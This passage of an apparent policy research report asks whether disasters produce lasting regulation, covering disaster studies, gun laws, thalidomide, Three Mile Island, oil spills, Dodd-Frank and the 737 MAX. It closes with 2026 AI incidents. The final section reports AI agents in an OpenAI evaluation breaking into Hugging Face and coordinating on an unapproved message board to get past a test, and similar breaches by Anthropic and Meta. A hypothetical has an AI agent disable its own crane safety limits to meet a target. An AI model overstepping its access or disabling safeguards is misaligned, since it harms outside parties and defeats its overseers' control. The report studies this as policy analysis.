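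The study's main weakness is that governments rated their own work. An official who has just seen a flood defence fail may rate it more harshly than before, which would make real improvements look smaller. Nohrstedt and colleagues checked the reports of two countries with large changes, Chile and Swaziland, and argue that governments had little reason to exaggerate because no money depended on the ratings. But the ratings could also miss laws that took more than a few years to pass, and most local measures.

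Studies of climate policy have reached similar results. The Niskanen Center's *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change* presents work by Sam Rowan of Concordia University, who found that temperature shocks and natural disasters did not seem to produce climate policy reforms at any level of government worldwide. More recently, Galanis and colleagues compared countries after the 1990 windstorms and found that the number of new climate laws per year rose least in those with the most damage. Luxembourg was the only country where it did not rise.

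Galanis and colleagues counted laws from 1991 to 2010, and much besides the storms could have affected legislation over those 20 years. A storm also gives a small country little reason to pass climate laws, because cutting its own emissions does almost nothing to prevent the next one. Its government has a reason to spend the money on repairs or flood defences instead. A law that required AI developers to fix the fault behind an incident would address the harm much more directly. The study of 85 countries is more relevant here because it measured policies that protect people directly, and it also found no effect.

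### What reforms after disasters have in common

Smaller studies can help explain why some disasters lead to reform. *Local adaptation policy responses to extreme weather events* (Giordono, Boudet and Gard-Murray, 2020) compared 15 American communities after floods, wildfires, tornadoes, extreme heat and other events. These events took place between March 2012 and June 2017, according to an Oregon State University summary (Rosbach, *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy*). Some communities made no policy changes afterwards.

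Communities adopted policies to prepare for future disasters under two combinations of conditions, both of which included an event with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration.

- In communities that leaned Democratic, the event also had concentrated media coverage.
- In communities that leaned Republican, residents had already experienced other uncommon weather events. They often prepared for future disasters without talking much about climate change.

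The changes were modest, such as firebreaks, levees and tornado shelters. None of the communities studied responded by limiting carbon emissions or requiring solar power. Most of the communities probably needed protection more urgently than a climate law, but the pattern also suggests that disasters tend to produce narrow remedies for the last event.

Fifteen communities are very few for this kind of analysis. Four conditions that can each be present or absent (many deaths, heavy coverage, earlier unusual events and a Democratic majority) give 16 possible combinations, so a single community could change the result. The researchers also did not examine communities without extreme weather, some of which may have built levees and shelters in the same years.

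People must also connect the event with the proposed reform. *Community adaptation efforts after extreme weather events*, an early conference summary of the project, reports that people in Snohomish County, Washington, blamed a landslide on unstable ground, logging and poor planning. In Yavapai County, Arizona, people blamed a wildfire on natural cycles and limited forest management. These explanations don't give people a reason to pass a climate law.

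Birkland's comparison of earthquakes with hurricanes suggests that expertise also matters. His lecture lists more than a dozen laws and programmes that followed earthquakes, including a hospital safety law that California adopted two years after the 1971 San Fernando earthquake. He knew of only one hurricane with as much influence on state policy, Andrew in 1992. The federal government has had an earthquake programme since 1977 but did not create one for wind damage until 2004.

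Because the list of earthquake laws starts from the laws, it cannot show what share of earthquakes led to one. The contrast with hurricanes is more useful, and Birkland suggests several reasons for it:

- A large community of engineers and scientists pressed for earthquake safety, while the equivalent group for hurricanes was small.
- People cannot see an earthquake coming, so they dread it more. Hurricane warnings let them prepare or leave.
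- Large earthquakes struck the same places repeatedly, but the effects of hurricanes were more scattered.
- Engineers can make buildings safer against earthquakes, whereas protection against hurricanes relies on unpopular limits on where people may build.

These differences all point in the same direction, so comparing only two types of disaster can't show which difference mattered most. The first difference fits the Swiss evidence that a coalition for change has to exist before the flood.

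### Which way the laws go

Luca and colleagues' most surprising result is that Republican-controlled legislatures enacted an estimated 115% more laws loosening gun restrictions in the year after a mass shooting. Shootings had no statistically significant effect on the number of gun laws enacted by Democratic-controlled legislatures. In the full sample, they did not significantly increase the number of laws tightening restrictions.

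| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more, not statistically significant |
| Gun laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more, not statistically significant |
| Laws that loosen restrictions | 115% more | Fewer, not statistically significant |

The difference is partly due to disagreement about what would stop shootings. Many Republicans believe that armed citizens can stop an attacker, so a shooting gives them a reason to arm more people they trust. In the year after a shooting at Santa Fe High School, for instance, Texas expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry weapons.

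Organisation may also have played a part. Luca and colleagues cite research showing that, in the years they studied, supporters of gun rights wrote more letters and gave more money than supporters of gun control, and that gun control organisations had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Luca and colleagues also tested whether gun owners in general were driving the laws, using the share of suicides involving a firearm as a stand-in for gun ownership, and found no significant relationship. Pressure from organised groups and legislators' own beliefs remain possible explanations, but the data are not enough to distinguish between them.

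The estimates for tighter laws were imprecise, so they do not rule out an effect. States did pass more laws tightening restrictions under both parties after shootings that killed 10 or more people, but this result rests on only 11 combinations of state and year. The method also cannot detect a law that all states passed in response to the same shooting, because it counts only differences between states as effects of the shooting.

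Two readers separately judged whether each law tightened or loosened restrictions, and they disagreed about 48% of the laws. The analysis of direction therefore uses only the 37% that both readers put in the same one of these two categories. In a test sample, the readers' judgements on such laws matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. But the analysis counts every law equally, regardless of how much it changed.

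Gun politics has also changed since 2014, when the data end. UCLA Anderson Review quotes Christopher Poliquin, one of the three researchers, who expected supporters of gun control to be better informed and "ready to promote specific policies" when later shootings occurred. If he is right, a similar shooting could lead to different laws today. The same article reports that more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions, so even a state that tightens its law after a shooting may have trouble enforcing it.

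For AI, the equivalent of a looser gun law might be federal preemption of state safety rules. Legislators could blame an incident on confusing state laws and present preemption as the remedy. Whether they succeed would depend on who controls the legislature, which side is better organised, and how frightening the incident was.

### How strong the evidence is for each link

The evidence is strongest for the first link between an incident and a lasting reform and gets weaker with each step.

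| Link | Strength of the evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A shock raises attention | Strong for the press, the public and the number of bills; mixed for party leaders | More attention, especially after deadly events |
| Attention changes the coalition | Moderate for shifts in votes; weak for opponents of reform changing sides | Mixed: one party may lose votes, but government can also become weaker and more divided |
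| The changed coalition enacts a law | Moderate evidence that disasters have little effect on average; some evidence that prepared coalitions do better | Depends on who holds power, and can be towards weaker rules |
| The law lasts | Very weak, since these studies mostly stop once a policy changes | Unknown |

The third row may be slightly too pessimistic, because some of what governments learn from a disaster is technical and slow, such as a revised inspection manual, and a count of laws would miss it.

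These averages also limit what anyone can learn from a handful of AI incidents. Suppose each incident has a 10% chance of leading to a safety law, independently of the others. The chance that five incidents produce no law is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each incident has a 30% chance, the figure is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Five incidents without a law would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 3.5 to 1. Exactly one law after five incidents would be even weaker evidence, because the chance of that is about 33% in the first case and 36% in the second.

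## Five industries after their disasters

The statistical studies average over many shocks and find that most have little effect on policy. Case histories show how a single reform happened, including who had been blocking it, what changed their position, and how much of the new law remained ten years later. Medicines, nuclear power, oil, banking and aircraft have each had at least one disaster that shaped how the United States regulates them. These famous cases can't show how often disasters lead to reform, but they can be compared on five points: whether the harm was visible and its cause agreed, whether a bill was already drafted, whether the industry split, who held power, and how much of the reform survived.

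### Medicines: thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

By the summer of 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the American drug industry for more than two years. He mainly wanted to lower prices by increasing competition, and his most controversial proposal would have changed the patent rules for prescription drugs, according to an oral history from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Eugene Beesley of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association told a House committee in June 1962 that patients could die if regulation unnecessarily delayed a lifesaving drug, according to testimony collected by the Cry Wolf Project. Kefauver's bill was "all but dead" by then, the historian Dominique Tobbell writes in *Allied Against Reform*.

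The thalidomide disaster revived it. Companies sold this sedative in 46 countries, and doctors recommended it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes how the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz traced an outbreak of birth defects to the drug. About a fifth of the mothers reported taking thalidomide when he first surveyed the parents of affected babies, and half did when he asked about it by name. He warned the manufacturer in November 1961, and many countries had banned the drug by the following March. More than 10,000 babies worldwide had birth defects attributed to it.

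The United States largely escaped the birth defects because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better safety data. But the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of them were pregnant, and 17 reported having babies with malformations. Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962. Both houses of Congress passed his revised bill unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

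The law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Before 1962, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object in time, but under the new law it had to wait for approval. The thalidomide scandal rescued Kefauver's bill, but his original aim had been to increase price competition. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, points out that Congress had removed most of the provisions meant to do that. The FDA itself had drafted the safety provisions that he added after the scandal.

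The drug industry stayed united. Drug companies and the American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, both feared government control over prescribing, and Tobbell shows that they regrouped quickly. In the summer of 1962 the manufacturers' association set up and funded a Commission on Drug Safety, with members split about equally between industry and academic medicine. The commission proposed a permanent advisory body, which its chairman likened to a supreme court for drug questions. The Drug Research Board followed, and companies and academic physicians used it to resist further reforms, such as shorter drug patents and government-run clinical trials.

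Congress also left the FDA short of money. Kennedy had announced a 25% increase in the agency's staff at the height of the scandal, but a few months later Congress eliminated the funds for it, an executive of the drug company Merck complained. *Distillations*, a history of science magazine, argues that repeated underfunding led the FDA to give companies a central role in regulation.

The main duty, to prove that drugs worked, survived all this and was still in force ten years later, as it is today. *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* (Greene and Podolsky, 2012) describes the FDA of 1962 as "threadbare", so the agency's new powers were a large change even without the price reforms. The industry's influence limited the reform but did not reverse it.

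### Nuclear power: Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a survey of alarming events in the history of technology, rates the harm as too small to measure. More than 100,000 people nevertheless left the area.

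A presidential commission soon established how the accident at Three Mile Island happened, and criticised the operators' training, the control room design and the attitude of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. People still disagreed about what the accident meant. Opponents of nuclear power saw proof that reactors were dangerous, while supporters pointed out that the containment building had held. Birkland thinks the accident's results were less concrete than those of the *Exxon Valdez* spill because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

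No single law resulted from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements for training, control rooms and emergency planning, and Congress made smaller changes. AI Impacts thinks the accident reinforced existing trends, since safety rules were already getting stricter and utilities had cancelled many planned plants. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's finding that the nuclear industry had lost much of its political power before 1979.

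The nuclear utilities responded with the unusual step of founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, which inspects plants and compares their performance. They had reason to police each other because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees found that this peer pressure worked partly because a government regulator with the power to close plants backed it. The public could not read the inspection reports, so outsiders had to take much of the improvement on trust.

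The institute and the stricter rules were still in place in 1989. By then the regulator was also simplifying the licensing of new plants, but no utility was starting one.

### Oil: *Exxon Valdez* and Deepwater Horizon

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled at least 10 million gallons of crude oil. Television showed oil-covered birds and otters, and nobody doubted whose ship was responsible. Birkland credits public outrage over this visible damage with ending 14 years of deadlock in Congress.

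Much of that deadlock was about preemption. Oil and shipping companies wanted a federal liability law that would override state laws, some of which set no limit on what a polluter had to pay. Legislators from coastal states, including Senator George Mitchell of Maine, refused to give up those state laws. Each side could block the other, so Congress passed no comprehensive law even though almost everyone recognised the problem.

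After the spill, the companies could no longer insist that federal law preempt state liability rules. The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 passed without a dissenting vote and let states keep stricter rules. It also phased in double hulls, which can keep the oil inside a tanker if the outer hull is pierced. The industry had already begun to split over double hulls. In April 1990 the oil company Conoco had announced that its new tankers would have them, which made it hard for other companies to call the design impractical. Ten years later the Act was still in force, and owners were gradually retiring their single-hulled ships.

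The Deepwater Horizon spill was much larger but led to less legislation. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and the well leaked for 87 days. The government estimated that it released 4.9 million barrels (about 206 million gallons), roughly 20 times as much as the *Exxon Valdez*. The House passed a safety bill by 209 votes to 193 in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. Two years later Congress directed most of the resulting water pollution fines to the Gulf states, which compensated the region but did not make drilling safer.

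There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- Congress had no long-debated drilling bill ready to pass.
- Many people on the Gulf coast depended on drilling for work, and their representatives fought the government's temporary ban on new deepwater wells.
- The heads of Exxon and Chevron told Congress in June 2010 that they would not have drilled the well as BP had. This split the industry over blame but not over regulation. If BP was a careless exception, its competitors could argue that they needed no new law.
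- Republicans won the House in November 2010, within seven months of the explosion.

The Interior Department could act without Congress. Its Minerals Management Service had both collected revenue from drilling and policed its safety, and the department divided these tasks among separate agencies. Critics called the old agency captured, and a 2008 investigation had found that some staff accepted gifts from oil companies. But in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan argued that the agency favoured production largely because presidents and Congress wanted oil and revenue. If he is right, the new safety agency would face much the same pressure. That agency was still separate in 2020, but in 2019 the next administration had loosened the department's main new safety rule for wells, which dated from 2016.

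### Banking: the 2008 crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

Millions of people lost their jobs or homes because of the bank failures of 2008, so the harm was plain, but there was less agreement about the cause. When a federal inquiry reported in January 2011, its members split along party lines and published three different explanations.

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act before the report came out. Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers, and President Obama signed the Act in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The Act set up a consumer protection bureau, which Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007, but the administration and Congress wrote most of the bill during the crisis. The bill got exactly the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

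The industry was partly divided. Small banks blamed Wall Street and won lighter treatment. Those with less than $10 billion in assets, for example, were exempt from the new bureau's inspections. Large banks kept fighting after the Act passed, because it left regulators to write hundreds of detailed rules. Culpepper would expect business to recover its influence in this setting.

In December 2014 Congress used a spending bill to weaken a Dodd-Frank provision on banks' trading in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. The evidence of bank influence on this change is unusually clear. *The New York Times* had reported in 2013 that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of an earlier House bill on the subject. The record of New York's RAISE Act contains no evidence of industry influence as direct as this.

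The larger rollback came in May 2018. Dodd-Frank had required stricter supervision of every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and let regulators decide how to treat banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Supporters presented the bill as relief for community banks, and 17 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus voted for it. The new threshold also helped much larger banks, including those with $200 billion in assets.

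Silicon Valley Bank, which had just over $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that its own looser rules after the 2018 law and its less assertive supervision had made it harder to oversee the bank effectively. Keeping the old threshold might not have prevented the failure, because many of the losses came from rising interest rates, a risk that earlier stress tests had not focused on.

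The heavier capital requirements and stress tests for the largest banks were still in place in 2020. The consumer bureau also survived, though Congress cut the ceiling on its funding by nearly half in 2025. The rollback shows how vulnerable laws are when they depend on a size threshold. Raising the revenue threshold in the state AI laws from $500 million to $5 billion would exempt many developers without removing any duties from the text.

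### Aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Investigators recovered the flight data and agreed on the software's role, although they gave different weight to maintenance and the pilots' actions.

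The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. Delegation gives a regulator access to expertise it lacks, but the employees who check the design still depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion. Congress had been moving towards more delegation, and a law that encouraged it took effect on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first crash.

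Congress had no reform bill ready, so it took 21 months after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash to pass one. It passed the bill in December 2020 as part of a large spending package, under a Republican president and Senate and a Democratic House. Boeing had no American competitor in large airliners that could disagree with it publicly over reform, but bereaved families and pilots' unions pressed for change. Foreign regulators also mattered, because China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did and could decide for themselves when to let it fly again.

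The law kept delegation but put it under closer control. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work, and manufacturers must disclose more about critical systems. The law is less than ten years old, and its record so far is mixed. In December 2022 Congress let two new versions of the MAX miss a deadline for better cockpit alerts, on condition that the aircraft receive other safety improvements. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. The FAA responded by capping production, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some final safety certificates for the aircraft again.

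### Which conditions recur

| Disaster | Harm visible, cause agreed? | Bill already drafted? | Did the industry split? | Who held power? | What survived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Yes, though mostly abroad | Yes, but stalled | No; doctors' leaders backed it | Democrats | Proof that drugs work; no price reform |
| Three Mile Island | Little harm; dispute over its meaning | No | No; it set up its own inspectors | Democrats | Training and emergency rules, industry inspections |
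| *Exxon Valdez* | Yes | Yes, in rival versions | Partly, over double hulls | Republican president, Democratic Congress | The Act and the move to double hulls |
| Deepwater Horizon | Yes | No | Over blame, not over rules | Democrats, until the House changed hands | A separate safety agency; a weakened drilling rule |
| 2008 banking crisis | Harm yes, cause disputed | Only parts | Partly, small banks against large | Democrats | Rules for the largest banks; less for medium-sized ones |
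| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | No | No domestic rival | Republican president and Senate, Democratic House | To date, closer control of delegation, with exceptions |

Visible harm comes closest to being a common condition for reform. All four disasters that led to a major law caused visible harm, but so did Deepwater Horizon, which did not lead to one. Agreement on the cause mattered less, since Congress passed Dodd-Frank while the parties were still arguing about what had caused the financial crisis.

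Having a bill already drafted seems to have helped mainly by speeding up reform. Kefauver's law passed about three months after he went to the press, while the aircraft law took 21 months and the banking law 22. The law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill took 17 months despite the earlier bills, because Congress still had to settle the dispute over the states. These windows lasted much longer than the three months in the invented example of households and developers. Hearings, investigations and further failures can evidently hold attention on an issue for two years.

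One-party control explains little about whether reform passed. In the summer of 2010, Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress and passed Dodd-Frank but failed to pass a drilling law, while divided governments passed the oil and aircraft laws. Reform did not require a split in the industry either, since the drug companies lost in 1962 without one.

Broad support may help a law last. Congress passed the 1962 and 1990 laws unanimously and has never reversed the main duties they imposed. It passed Dodd-Frank with no votes to spare in the Senate and narrowed it eight years later. But a vote can be unanimous because the sponsors had already given up what the industry cared about most, as happened with drug prices.

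The type of rule may also matter. An inspector can easily see whether a tanker has two hulls, and an owner who has paid for the second hull wants competitors to pay for one too. Supervising a bank or an oil well depends on continuous judgement, so a new administration can weaken it without repealing anything. This suggests that a requirement for AI developers to publish a test result would be harder to weaken unnoticed than a duty to manage risks "adequately". Six cases are far too few to confirm any of these patterns, especially since several conditions changed together.

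### How far reforms go and what they build on

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) finds a similar range of outcomes in ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in industrialised democracies. Responses range from cosmetic measures that disguise inaction to stronger incentives, disclosure duties, stricter standards and the reorganisation of whole agencies.

The Deepwater Horizon explosion led to both cosmetic and structural changes. In June 2010, two months after the explosion, the Interior Department renamed the Minerals Management Service, which by itself changed nothing. The department later split it into separate agencies, which was a structural reform. Someone judging the response that June would have called it cosmetic, so the timing of an assessment can change its result.

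In the closing chapter of *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose crises that were typically followed by some regulatory change, because they wanted to know how rules change rather than whether they do. Their cases therefore can't show how often crises lead to reform. They note that some crises, perhaps including Hurricane Katrina, lead to little change, and that some reforms happen without a crisis, such as the American programme to reduce acid rain in the Clean Air Act of 1990.

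Chatham House, a London think tank, applies the history of crises to AI. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of private companies have made binding global rules almost impossible. They think a major AI crisis could open the way, but only for governments that have prepared. They compare three crises, using desk research and interviews:

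- The 2008 crisis led to tighter international capital rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and could act fast.
- WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act.
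- COVID-19 officially killed more than 7 million people but left little durable international machinery. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything, and governments disputed where the virus had come from and who was to blame.

Chatham House concludes from these cases that crisis-driven governance works best when it builds on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. It recommends drafting treaties in advance, giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and preparing technical measures such as procedures for shutting down a model.

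The American cases support part of this argument. The FDA could draft Kefauver's new safety clauses because it already knew where the old law failed, and the Interior Department could reorganise offshore regulation while the Senate did nothing. But some kind of regulator existed before all six disasters, so having one cannot explain why some disasters led to stronger and more lasting reforms than others, though the regulator's strength and independence might. In offshore drilling and aircraft certification, the regulator was also part of the problem. Giving more power to an agency that already depends on the industry could strengthen the companies' position.

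Chatham House also judges success mainly by the governance that a crisis produced. It counts Dodd-Frank among the sweeping reforms after 2008, but Congress later rolled back parts of it. The report's advice is more convincing on reaching agreements quickly than on keeping them.

### When a crisis helps bad policy

A crisis can also give power to people whose plan has little to do with it. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the example people usually cite. Some American conservatives had called for removing Saddam Hussein since the late 1990s, but George W. Bush campaigned in 2000 against using American troops to rebuild other countries. The attacks of 11 September 2001 strengthened the advocates of war, although investigators never found that Iraq had helped carry them out. The administration justified the invasion largely by citing weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

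This sequence fits Kingdon's theory well, since the advocates of war had their proposal ready before the attacks. The public had not demanded an invasion of Iraq before the administration began to argue for one. Similarly, an AI-assisted terrorist attack might strengthen officials who want the military to control frontier AI, even if the attackers had used a freely available model that such control would not have affected. The analogy has limits, since it is easier for a president to start a war than for a regulatory law to pass, and historians still disagree about how much the September 11 attacks explain the invasion.

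European policy on genetically modified food may be another example. Opposition to the food rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, after British scientists linked mad cow disease to deaths in people. The disease had spread through cattle feed and had nothing to do with genetic modification. AI Impacts lists the outbreak among the events that contributed to a de facto European moratorium on modified crops, but rates its relevance to the technology as low. It also warns that it did not study all its examples thoroughly, so the link between the outbreak and the moratorium is only suggestive.

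Even the reform of 1962 has critics. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls it "crisis-driven regulatory panic" because it relied on animal tests, although thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 in the following decade. Some patients probably waited longer for useful treatments, or never got them.

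However, the fall of about two thirds overstates the loss, because some of the missing drugs would not have worked. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found that roughly 1,000 lacked good evidence of effectiveness. The criticism about animals is also incomplete. Thalidomide harms rabbit embryos, so tests on more species could have revealed the danger.

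Stricter nuclear power rules after Three Mile Island probably made reactors safer but also more expensive. Where utilities burned coal instead, air pollution killed people whose deaths are missing from every account of the accident. A reform can therefore overcome industry opposition and last for decades, yet still leave the public worse off.

### Near misses and "warning shots"

Some people who worry about advanced AI expect a "warning shot" to make governments act. AI Impacts quotes a strict definition of the term as a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. Most people use it more loosely for any smaller disaster or near miss that reveals a greater danger. AI Impacts prefers "warning sign" for this broader category.

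The expectation that incidents will lead to reform is partly reasonable. It is easy to put off dealing with abstract risks, and reform came within 17 months of the *Exxon Valdez* spill after experts and legislators had failed to achieve it for 14 years. But critics object that people cannot tell what caused an incident just from seeing it happen. Suppose an AI agent that runs a port's cranes disables its own safety limits to meet a target, and a crane collapses. The port blames a network fault, the developer blames the port's settings, and investigators publish the real cause eight months later. By then, most people have either forgotten the accident or blamed it on bad maintenance. Voters and officials would recognise it as a warning only if they had already heard why an AI system might disable its own safety limits.

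Near misses are even more ambiguous, because people can read the same event as a sign that disaster was close or that the safeguards worked. In a 2008 study, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who learned of a near miss tended to make riskier choices, treating the lucky escape as a success.

The nuclear and aircraft disasters both followed ignored near misses. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as a similar one later did at Three Mile Island, which had the same type of reactor. The Davis-Besse operators recognised the problem in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that other operators might not, but the company did not pass the warning to its customers. In Indonesia, the 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018 had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, when an extra pilot in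 the cockpit helped the crew regain control. The airline kept the aircraft in service.

Even a fatal accident may not prompt regulators to act in time to prevent another. After the first MAX crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

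Thalidomide is an exception, because for the United States it was largely a near miss. Photographs of injured children abroad showed Americans what failure would look like, and they knew that a single official had kept the drug off the market at home. A near miss may persuade people when they can compare it with a disaster elsewhere and when someone like Kefauver is ready to explain the connection.

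Governments can also avoid relying on public alarm to prompt reform. *Policy Shock* recommends permanent expert agencies that investigate crises and propose reforms. The United States already has one for transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board. It cannot force regulators to follow its advice, but it publishes findings that are independent of the manufacturer and the FAA.

Aviation developed an industry-wide system for reporting near misses only after a fatal crash that repeated one. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Washington and narrowly avoided a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976, NASA began collecting confidential reports of such incidents for the whole industry, with some protection from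 penalties for people who report honest mistakes.

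## The 2026 AI incidents: voters, donors and employees

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar breaches. The incidents came less than four months before the congressional elections, so they offer a test of whether AI incidents attract attention and whether that attention changes a blocking coalition. The test is messy because voters had been turning against AI for at least a year and had other reasons to do so.

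### What became public, and when

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The agents reached a limited set of the company's internal datasets and several of its credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intrusion had happened during one of its model evaluations.

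The scale of the incident became clear on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and METR, an AI research institute, published an independent review. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. They were looking for a way past a common test of hacking ability.

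OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The public learned of this alert two months later, but heard about the attack much sooner because the agents had reached an outside company, which detected them and announced it. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public would have depended on OpenAI to report what had happened.

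On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the news agency Anadolu. Meta had reported a similar incident by late August.

### How well the incidents fit the definition of a focusing event

The attack on Hugging Face meets most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, and Hugging Face said it was unlike anything the company had handled before. Members of Congress expressed alarm when the news broke in July, so policymakers and the public seem to have learned of it at about the same time.

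The attack is a weaker focusing event because its harm was limited. People who had never used Hugging Face lost nothing, and Americans saw nothing like the oil-covered birds that were on television after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The attack counts as a focusing event mainly because it revealed that something worse could happen, which people usually need an expert to explain.

OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and described it as evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards could work around controls and take dangerous actions without being told to. Companies in this position more often try to contain the issue. But OpenAI also promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access, so a reader could equally conclude that the company was fixing an engineering fault.

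Anthropic's disclosure fits the definition less well. The oldest breaches were about three months old by then, so the public learned of them from the company's own account rather than witnessing a sudden event. Each further disclosure also makes such breaches look less rare. But reports from three developers make it hard to blame one careless company, as Exxon and Chevron did when they distanced themselves from BP in 2010. The research DeLeo and colleagues cite on accumulated experience would suggest that the series matters more than any one breach.

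### Public opinion before July

Americans were already growing more worried about AI before the attack. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share who expected more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In its polls, the share who said AI does more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

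Most people also wanted more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in early 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

Many people also suspected something close to regulatory capture. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes a poll of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, in which 43% said the rules proposed by the AI industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies. Only 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and a third were unsure.

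Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports a poll of closely contested congressional districts, dated 1 July, in which 65% had an unfavourable view of AI companies and 23% a favourable one. Navigator is a progressive polling project, and some of its questions use loaded wording, such as one asking whether AI chief executives were "part of a corrupt elite". The question about AI companies is worded more plainly, so its results are more reliable.

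Because these figures were already high, the incidents could do only a little to change what people thought of the companies or of regulation, but much more to change how much people cared.

### What changed after July

The most widely quoted figure comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Ipsos interviewed 1,277 adults online, with a margin of error of three percentage points. Reuters gave no earlier result for this question, so the figure can't show whether concern had risen.

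The same poll does track one question over time. The share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone could produce a three-point rise. Both readings also came after the attack, so they cannot measure its immediate effect.

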